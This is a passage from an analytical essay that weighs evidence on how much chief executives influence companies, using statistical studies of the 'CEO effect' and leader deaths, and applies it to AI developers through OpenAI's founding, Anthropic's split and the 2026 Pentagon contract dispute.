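Differences between managers explained about 11 more percentage points of the variation in how many acquisitions companies made, but only about 5 more points of the variation in return on assets. Leaders thus seem to have a clearer effect on companies' actions than on their profits, so a study of profits may understate leaders' influence on a developer's direction. The differences in earnings were still large, as managers in the top quarter raised return on assets by about 3 percentage points and those in the bottom quarter lowered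 it by about as much.

Boards do not hire at random, however. A board that wants to grow by acquisition may hire someone known for acquisitions, and the company might then have bought other businesses under any likely candidate. Bertrand and Schoar found that policies changed after the new manager arrived and not in the three years before, which suggests that the managers helped bring about the changes. But Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured the managers' causal effect. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, point out that another team could not reproduce the result in a larger sample.

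### How luck can look like leadership

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a company earns 10% or 0% each year, and its leaders have no influence. Three leaders serve two years each.

| Leader | First year | Second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A looks brilliant and C looks hopeless. The total variation is the sum of each year's squared distance from the overall average of 5%. Each of the six years is 5 points away, so the total is 6 × 25 = 150. If every year had matched its leader's own average, the total would have been 100, because the four years under A and C would still contribute 25 each and the two under B would contribute nothing. The calculated CEO effect is therefore 100/150, or 67%, even though the leaders had no effect on the company's results.

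These tosses fell in an unusually neat pattern, but the average over all possible tosses is still 40%. The average would fall to 14% if each leader served five years and to 7% if each served ten, because the share of heads is usually closer to half in a long run of tosses than in a short one. Quigley and Hambrick observed each chief executive for only five or six years on average.

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza tested how much of the "CEO effect", the share of variation in company returns attributed to the chief executive, could be due to chance. According to Carrier Management (2015), he used data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 and found a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every return with a random number, kept the companies, leaders and dates the same, and repeated this 100 times. Random returns should have produced no CEO effect, but it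 averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says*, he thought the typical chief executive leaves too soon for good and bad luck to even out.

Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. They repeated the test without chief executives who had served only one year, and random numbers still produced an effect of 11.0%. This is the effect we would expect from chance alone. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the method could fit 2,228 extra averages to the noise in 20,348 yearly results, and 2,228 is 11% of 20,348.

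When Quigley and Graffin applied a standard statistical correction for this, the effect fell to zero in the random data but only from 18% to 13% in the real data. They also used multilevel modelling, which estimates how much more leaders' averages vary than they would from noise alone. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

That answers the objection about short tenures, but luck can also carry over from one year to the next. Fitza's original random numbers were independent from year to year, whereas a real chief executive may inherit a successful product or a long lawsuit. In *How Much Do CEOs Really Matter?* (2017), Fitza argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leaders is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

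Quigley and Graffin acknowledged that they could not rule out lasting luck. Their example was Mary Barra, who as head of General Motors had to deal with a recall of faulty ignition switches caused by much earlier decisions. But they expected such events to cancel out across many leaders, because luck can hide real differences between leaders as easily as it can create false ones.

This is doubtful, because luck that is unrelated to skill increases the variation in leaders' results on average. Suppose half of leaders add 2 points to returns and half subtract 2, while lasting luck adds or subtracts 1 at random. The leaders' results are +3, +1, −1 and −3 in equal numbers. The average square of these results is 5, compared with 4 without luck, so a fifth of the measured CEO effect would be luck, even though luck made half of the good leaders look worse.

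Two recent studies try other ways around the problem. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing who a company's chief executive is helps to predict company results that were not used to fit the statistical model. The data covered 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years, and this knowledge improved the predictions very little in any of nearly 100 versions of the test. This is strong evidence against large, steady effects on performance, but weaker evidence about a leader who makes one very important decision and otherwise runs the company much as anyone else would.

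Koren, Orbán and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and firm performance*, used records of every Hungarian company from 1992 to 2022. They assigned made-up changes of leader to companies whose leader had stayed, and compared the apparent effects with those of real changes. After this correction, a better chief executive raised a company's performance by 3% and a worse one lowered it by 2%. Koren and colleagues treat strategy as the owners' decision and daily operations as the chief executive's, so these figures probably miss much of the influence of a founder who controls both.

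The usual estimates of a leader's effect on profits, 15% to 20%, are therefore probably too high, though attributing the whole effect to luck would go too far.

### When leaders die

When a leader dies suddenly, an organisation changes leader at a time nobody chose. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied this idea to national leaders. From records covering 130 countries since 1945, they selected 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. They excluded assassinations, which may result from a country's troubles.

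Growth did not change on average, since good leaders die as well as bad ones. But the variance of the changes in growth around these deaths was 31% higher than at other times. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, which is a variance of 36, and the variance of a five-year average is a fifth of that, or 7.2. Differences between leaders added 31% to it, or about 2.2, which has a square root of about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than another therefore raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than any other two. If they are more alike, the true effect is larger.

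The estimate for autocrats was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to restrain them. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. However, Easterly and Pennings found leaders with statistically significant effects on growth no more often in non-democratic countries than in democratic ones. Both results could be right if growth is also more erratic under autocrats, which would make a leader's effect harder to detect. Still, they leave some doubt about how much institutions limit leaders' effects.

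A founder whose board cannot remove them resembles an autocrat without a legislature. But customers and employees can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country, which limits what such a founder can do.

Jenter and colleagues studied 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, including 152 who died suddenly. After a sudden death, the change in share price reflects how investors compare the dead leader with the expected successor. This comes close to testing whether a plausible replacement would have done differently, except that investors judge only what the company is worth to them.

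Share prices fell by about 1% on average over four days, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. On average, prices fell by 5.9% after young founders died and rose by 7.0% after old founders died. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would increase the effect of both good and bad leadership.

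Investors also seem to have had some idea of these leaders' value. Relative to similar companies, those whose shares had reacted worst to the death were 14.2 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than those whose shares had reacted best. An earlier study of 109 deaths found no unusual changes in company performance. Jenter and colleagues also found none on average, because gains at some companies offset losses at others.

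Share prices fell by 4.0% on average at companies that had listed within the previous six years, and rose slightly at older ones. They fell by 6.7% among the smallest third of companies and rose by 1.6% among the largest third. These results have conflicting implications for a developer such as Anthropic, which is newly listed and still run by its founders but already very large.

### When leaders are in hospital

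Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used data on 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012 to study what happens when chief executives go into hospital, which takes them away from work without ending their appointment. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, at growing or family-controlled companies, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Frontier developers are growing fast and rely on scarce researchers, which is some reason to expect their leaders to matter more than most.

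The illness of other senior executives had no similar effect. But Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle divided up the variation in results among 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and found that the other managers did matter, though less than the chief executive.

The hospital stays show that a company does worse when nobody can fully do the chief executive's job. That could be true even if every qualified person would do the job the same way, so the stays don't measure a leader's personal influence. The Danish companies were also mostly small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen taught. A company with thousands of employees can more easily share out an absent leader's work.

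### When a leading scientist dies

Frontier developers are also research organisations, and a leading scientist can influence what others work on without being in charge of them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

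After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many were newcomers who drew on different earlier work. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

The star had therefore influenced the field's direction more than its total output. An admired research chief at an AI company could have a similar effect by attracting people to one approach and discouraging them from trying others. The comparison is limited because a university scientist can enter a new field without asking its leading figure, whereas a company researcher needs permission and computing power. Rival developers can still try approaches the company neglects, as outsiders did in academia.

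### How much freedom a leader has

Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea of managerial discretion, the range of choices open to an executive, in 1987 to explain why leaders matter a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others. Discretion depends on the environment, the organisation and the leader's own character, since some people see options that others miss. Researchers have found, for example, that the CEO effect is much larger in the United States than in Japan, which they link to different attitudes to individual action and risk.

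Frontier developers have features that widen their leaders' discretion and others that narrow it.

| Feature | Effect on discretion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting control | Wider | Other shareholders cannot easily remove the leader or block a plan |
| Uncertain technology | Wider | Nobody can prove in advance which research will succeed, so a board has little basis for overruling the leader |
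| Fast growth | Wider | New money and staff can go to new projects without taking them from old ones |
| Self-written safety frameworks | Wider | The company can change its own rules |
| Dependence on outside capital | Narrower | Investors can refuse to provide more money |
| Dependence on computing power | Narrower | Long contracts commit the company to spending that it can meet only by earning or raising more |
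| Customers and researchers who can leave | Narrower | Falling behind quickly becomes expensive |

A founder with most of the votes can choose the board but cannot make anyone buy new shares. Investors can therefore stop a plan that needs their money by refusing to fund it, even if they have no votes. Google and Meta depend less on investors than Anthropic and OpenAI do, because search and advertising bring in so much money.

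Leaders probably have the most discretion over decisions that cost little compared with computing power, such as whom to promote, which research idea to try first, or whether to support a law. They have less discretion over the pace of development, because a long slowdown would affect revenue, fundraising and recruitment together. They may still have some room to slow down, as OpenAI did in August 2026, if investors and customers expect the delay to be short or to prevent an expensive accident.

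Even wide discretion does not guarantee much personal influence, since the likely replacements might all have used it in the same way.

### Applying these findings to AI companies

None of these studies measures the effect of leaders at frontier developers, and the usual methods would not work well there. Five Western companies are too few for a reliable average, and most have short histories. Fitza, like Quigley and Graffin, also had to exclude any company that had only one chief executive during the study period, because these methods cannot separate that leader's effect from the company's. The same rule would exclude Meta and Anthropic.

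Even at companies that have changed leaders, the estimated CEO effect depends on how researchers assign credit for performance that could be due to either the leader or the company. Quigley and Graffin's estimate rose from 18% to 53% when they credited leaders before allowing for year, industry or company. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) also found a much larger effect than usual after refining how it allowed for each leader's circumstances. A founder may have chosen the company's staff, strategy and legal form, so some of what looks like a company effect may be the founder's.

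The standard method can also miss a leader who changes a whole industry. If one company releases a product early and every rival speeds up in response, all their results change together. The method then attributes the change to the year or the industry rather than to the leader who started it. In a close race between a few companies, this influence on rivals could be the largest effect any leader has.

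Profits and share prices are also poor measures of safety. Wealth and Society's *HEC Paris study links CEO influence to a 30% difference* describes a study that linked about 30% of the variation in companies' social responsibility to their chief executives. That share is larger than most estimates for profit, and it fits Bertrand and Schoar's finding that managers affect some decisions more than they affect earnings. But social responsibility at ordinary companies is very different from preventing a rare catastrophe.

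Rare catastrophes are very hard to study with any of these methods. Suppose one leader accepts a 2% chance of disaster each year and a more careful leader would reduce it to 1%. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, but the chance of getting through five years without a disaster would be about 90% under the first leader and 95% under the second, so their records would most likely look the same.

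## Where have leaders' convictions and quarrels changed what developers do?

Statistics on ordinary chief executives cannot show how much Amodei or Altman has changed AI development. Their decisions are more informative, especially where several people faced the same choice at about the same time. If one leader refuses what another accepts within hours, the second leader's decision gives some idea of what a replacement for the first might have done.

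### OpenAI's founding and Musk's exit

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. They were united by fear of what AI might do to humanity, according to expanding.mind's outline of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of the company. The outline links Musk's later exit and the rising cost of computing to OpenAI's decision to let investors earn a limited profit and to Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and also took his quarrel with OpenAI to court.

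Even without OpenAI, Google would probably have faced American competition in AI, since Facebook already had a research laboratory. But few investors in 2015 would have funded a new laboratory whose stated aim was AGI, so OpenAI's founders, acting on their fears, probably created such a rival earlier than the market would have.

Musk's exit from OpenAI seems to have mattered less, because OpenAI would probably have needed commercial money even if he had stayed, though perhaps a few years later. In 2021 Amodei expected AGI to cost about $10 billion to build, more than almost any donor could give, and developers now spend many times that.

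### Why Amodei's group left OpenAI

In December 2020, Amodei told staff at an online meeting that he and six colleagues were leaving OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. The journalist Kevin Roose gave a detailed account of the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat messages.

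The first serious quarrel was over money. According to 龙's retelling of Roose's account in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Musk was withdrawing in 2017 and OpenAI badly needed funds. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed the "Countries Plan", an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually seize such an important technology from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first. Amodei objected by email that December, warning that the plan would intensify an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

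OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The New Yorker had also reported the plan, after reviewing documents from the time. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, calling it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Clark left with Amodei and now works for a competitor, but the documents make it hard to doubt that OpenAI's leaders discussed something like it. How seriously they took it is still disputed. OpenAI shelved the idea when Microsoft invested, so Amodei's objection may have made little difference.

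The Microsoft deal caused another dispute. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not block a merger with such a project. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei concluded that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never asked, and had then lied about it. His inference about the negotiation is much weaker evidence than the emails about the Countries Plan.

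The two sides also disagree about motives. In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that the group had trusted one another and had believed in both building larger models and having strong safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*). But 龙 reports that the exit agreement barred both sides from disparaging each other, so their public accounts would probably have been polite whatever had happened. In private, OpenAI employees described Amodei and his sister Daniela as power-hungry hypocrites who warned about AI while speeding up the race.

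Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence that safety was a real concern, but also found personal slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Dario Amodei kept Brockman off the project that built the GPT language models, and Daniela Amodei offered to give up her role leading it rather than let Brockman join, according to a summary by the training company SmarterX. By 2020 Altman had accused the Amodeis of plotting against him.

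Before leaving, Amodei asked for a safety veto over new products. According to 龙, he expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would force a compromise. Amodei thought a veto would make releases safer, but it would also have given his group a great deal of power, so the request doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### Did the splits add competitors?

OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after Amodei's group left and remained at the frontier, so Anthropic became an additional competitor rather than a replacement for OpenAI. xAI was also an additional competitor, although it has stayed behind the leaders.

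Another start-up might have taken Anthropic's place, but few people in 2021 had its founders' experience. They had helped to build GPT-3 at OpenAI. Their exit terms let them take some internal research documents and recruit colleagues freely for a few weeks. In return, they agreed not to hire from OpenAI for the following year. Later start-ups with famous founders, such as Character.AI and Thinking Machines, lost many of them to larger companies and did not become frontier developers.

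In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, according to 龙, until the physicist Jared Kaplan suggested that the people most concerned about safety should leave together. If Roose's sources remember this correctly, Anthropic exists partly because of Kaplan's advice.

The people who left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic may have sped up the race, even though they also spread safety frameworks. News of Anthropic's chatbot made OpenAI hurry ChatGPT's release. In Gan's scenario, a third racing developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, but that calculation assumes equal developers, and Anthropic began with no computing power. Dario Amodei had imagined a laboratory of about 50 people. Daniela Amodei told Roose that the founders now wonder whether they might accidentally make things worse.

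Amodei had a chance to reduce the number of competitors in November 2023. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Altman, and it reportedly offered Amodei the job and considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Reuters, writes that Amodei declined both offers. Another founder might have accepted, since the job would have brought control of the world's best-known AI company. However, the board took Altman back within days and might not have managed to complete a merger.

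### Technical bets

Amodei's best-known technical conviction was that AI would become more intelligent mainly by getting bigger. He argued this in a 2017 internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", which 龙 credits with turning OpenAI towards large language models. His team later worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing power, data and size.

Others at OpenAI and elsewhere held similar views. According to the outline of Hao's book, Sutskever's belief in scale became OpenAI's "religion". Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, where Amodei had worked, published evidence in December 2017 that scale brought predictable gains. Google had published the transformer earlier that year, and its researchers had built a capable chatbot by 2021.

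OpenAI kept building larger models after Amodei left, so another research chief would probably have made the same bet eventually. Amodei may have made it happen sooner, because an early believer can get computing power for a large experiment before the results convince everyone else. No one knows how long OpenAI would have waited without him. Much of the evidence about who believed what in 2017 comes from people who turned out to be right and have good reason to remember being right early.

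Amodei's caution also delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI by several months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese version of a profile in The Information. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI. Few other research chiefs would have caused this delay, since OpenAI badly needed the money and GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI. The delay is a clearer sign of personal influence than the essay, though much less important.

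At Meta, by contrast, Yann LeCun argued for years that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He had founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013, and he preferred "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Meta nevertheless released large language models, and Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of its AI work during the hiring drive of summer 2025. LeCun left at the end of that year to found a company based on his approach.

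Many academics shared LeCun's doubts, and so did David Silver, whose start-up is pursuing systems that learn from experience. But every leading developer was putting most of its money into language models, and Zuckerberg, who had voting control of Meta, wanted Meta to compete with those developers. LeCun's scepticism may have slowed Meta's shift towards language models, but it did not prevent it. A chief scientist with more conventional views would probably have led much the same programme.

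### Two answers to the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) made the same demand of several developers. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of their leaders.

Anthropic was already supplying the military under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was also the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But its contract terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

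Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, according to the court record described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove its safeguards. In a passage reproduced by skybrian-links (2026), Amodei called the threats contradictory because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential. He refused the terms on 26 February.

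Altman announced OpenAI's agreement the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic's, plus a third against automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. The companies differed in how far they were willing to rely on existing law.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied to existing rules |
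| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |

Existing law may not be enough to prevent mass surveillance. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, and that civil liberties law does not anticipate this. A contract that allows all lawful uses would allow this kind of surveillance too. OpenAI partly addressed the problem on 2 March by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate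 agreement.

The limit on weapons depends heavily on the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also runs its models only in the cloud, behind its own filters, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take directions from a cloud model, and OpenAI would then rely on its filters and staff to notice this use.

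Critics doubted that the limits would hold. The Transformer article *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) pointed to the lack of proof. OpenAI's statement included only extracts from the contract.

Almost all the explanations for why Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed come from the people involved. Amodei told an interviewer that the Pentagon had made no meaningful concession on his two exceptions, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic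 suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

### The staff letter

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had over 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google.

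The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A company gains little by refusing if it expects its rival to sign, because the military will get its AI anyway, but it has more reason to hold out if it knows the others will refuse too. This resembles the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint lasts only if each firm expects it of the other.

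OpenAI signed the deal before the letter could have much effect. By 10 March nearly 900 people had signed the letter, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in a court filing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. The protests may have encouraged OpenAI to add its surveillance clause on 2 March, but OpenAI said the clause clarified what both sides already intended.

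Google later made its own deal with the Pentagon. An open letter against it had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to Fortune (2026), but did not stop it.

### Blacklisting and the courts

Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* describes how the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered that it be removed within 180 days. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, stressed that the label affected only customers' use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

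Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it, and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage Claude, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

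On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the government did not need to show a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could restrict functions the military relied on. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product.

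Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, only one of the two designations remains in force.

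If Judge Lin is right about the government's motive, how Amodei refused the terms also affected the outcome. A chief executive who refused the same terms quietly might have lost the contract but avoided the label.

### Would another leader have refused?

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's formula within hours of Anthropic's refusal, and Google followed within about two months. An outsider running Anthropic would therefore probably have looked for wording the company could sign. Its investors might have preferred that, since some complained to The Information that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives, including about the conflict with the Pentagon.

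But Anthropic's board would more plausibly have chosen one of the other co-founders, who had left OpenAI with Amodei, shared many of his views, and might well have refused too. So the refusal is good evidence that the founding group's convictions mattered, but weaker evidence that Amodei's did in particular.

Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract itself. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year in early March, so $200 million was only about 1% of a year's revenue. Losing other customers was a much larger risk, and Amodei could not have known in February whether they would leave.

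Some consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic instead. Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% and that Claude climbed to second place in Apple's App Store. The 295% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people usually uninstall ChatGPT in a day.

Anthropic's refusal affected the terms of military AI more than its use. Goldman, citing The Washington Post, writes that during the dispute the military used a targeting system that included Claude in its campaign in Iran. Helping people choose targets was not one of the two uses Anthropic had objected to. OpenAI was eager to show that its contract had stronger protections than Anthropic's, and it might not have been if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms without a public dispute.

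### The feud between Altman and Amodei

Amodei told employees that OpenAI's approach to the deal was "safety theater" and that some of Altman's statements were "straight up lies". Altman, seemingly in response, said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. Their companies had already clashed that month over Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". At a summit in India on 19 February, the two did not join hands for a group photograph with the prime minister, though Altman later said he had simply been confused.

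The hostility goes back much further. Roose reports that Amodei called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal chat system, and that in 2023 a communications executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked. According to The Information, Amodei has long feared that Altman will end up controlling the most powerful AI.

That fear is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which leads teams in their model to take fewer precautions. If Amodei has that fear, he has a reason to race that a successor with no history at OpenAI would not have.

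So far, the feud has affected the companies' conduct less than the insults suggest. The two companies have tested each other's models for safety. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer all developers the same terms. By September 2026 both companies were calling for slower development. Even their disagreement over advertising has a commercial explanation, because OpenAI has far more free users to pay for than Anthropic does.

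### What leaders asked for in the summer of 2026

Leaders also influence which public rules their companies support. In the summer of 2026, several leaders published proposals for governing advanced AI, after the government had twice stepped in to restrict or delay frontier models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, companies were also worried about Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had reached frontier-level performance.

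Amodei's proposal was the most detailed. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. In July he also called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

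| Leader | Proposal | Commercial advantage | Possible commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary tests that could become compulsory | Google can afford certification more easily than a start-up | The body could eventually restrict Google's own models |
| Jensen Huang | No restrictions on open-weight models | Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them | Little |
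| Dario Amodei | Compulsory testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation | Chinese and open-weight competitors would be weaker | The government could block Claude, and Nvidia would resent the chip controls |
| Sam Altman | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | Certified allies would be ready customers for American AI | Government tools for slowing development could delay OpenAI's models |
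| Mark Zuckerberg | Wide access to "personal superintelligence" | Meta can reach billions of people through its apps | Little |

Every leader's proposal would help their own company in some way, so none of them is strong evidence of personal conviction. Altman's wider argument for "democratic AI" is that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to increase their power. He made this argument in a 2024 newspaper article, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). He may well believe it, but it also suits a company that wants the American government to support its growth.

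Amodei, Hassabis and Altman have very different temperaments, but they reached similar conclusions within five weeks. Axios found that all three wanted outside testing before release, an American-led system, and limits on access to the most dangerous models. Recent scares and government interventions explain this agreement better than their personalities do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that even a leader who cares only about profit may want rules that also bind rivals. Critics fear that complicated rules would protect the largest developers from smaller ones.

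Huang's open letter on open-weight models is more revealing, because three companies with similar interests responded differently. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models, which free alternatives could undercut. OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

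Commercial interest may explain why Anthropic wanted to decline, but not why the other two signed. Google also sells cloud computing, which customers can use to run open models, and OpenAI may have wanted to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Anthropic had similar reasons to avoid a quarrel, especially just before it went public. A more conventional chief executive might have signed, since the letter committed the company to very little.

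Amodei's support for compulsory testing also came only months after the same government blacklisted his company. He asked for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but a profit-seeking leader in his position would still have had unusually good reason to fear giving officials power over releases. His position was consistent with Anthropic's earlier support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

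### Would someone else have done it anyway?

A leader who refuses to do something profitable may only pass the opportunity to somebody else. A board that wants it done can appoint a more willing chief executive. If the company also refuses, a rival can take its customers and revenue, and eventually the lead. On this view, a leader's convictions affect who does something but not whether it happens, and refusing may leave the most careful people with the least influence. Brockman and Sutskever reportedly reasoned this way about governments and AGI, and so did Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause.

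Several of these cases support the argument. In 2018, after employees protested, Google declined to renew its work analysing military drone footage, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over. OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier almost immediately. Meta pursued language models despite LeCun's doubts, and OpenAI continued to build larger models after refusing Amodei's group a veto.

It predicts less well what happens to a leader who refuses. Amodei kept his job after defying the Pentagon, and Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. But the contract he refused was worth about 1% of annual revenue. Refusing to train the next model would be far more expensive, so Anthropic's survival in 2026 gives little reassurance to a leader considering that.

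Someone else is also more likely to step in when many people could do so. Several companies could supply the Pentagon with a language model, so Anthropic's refusal delayed the military very little. But very few groups could have founded a company like Anthropic in 2021. If Amodei had gone to DeepMind instead, there might have been one fewer frontier developer for years.

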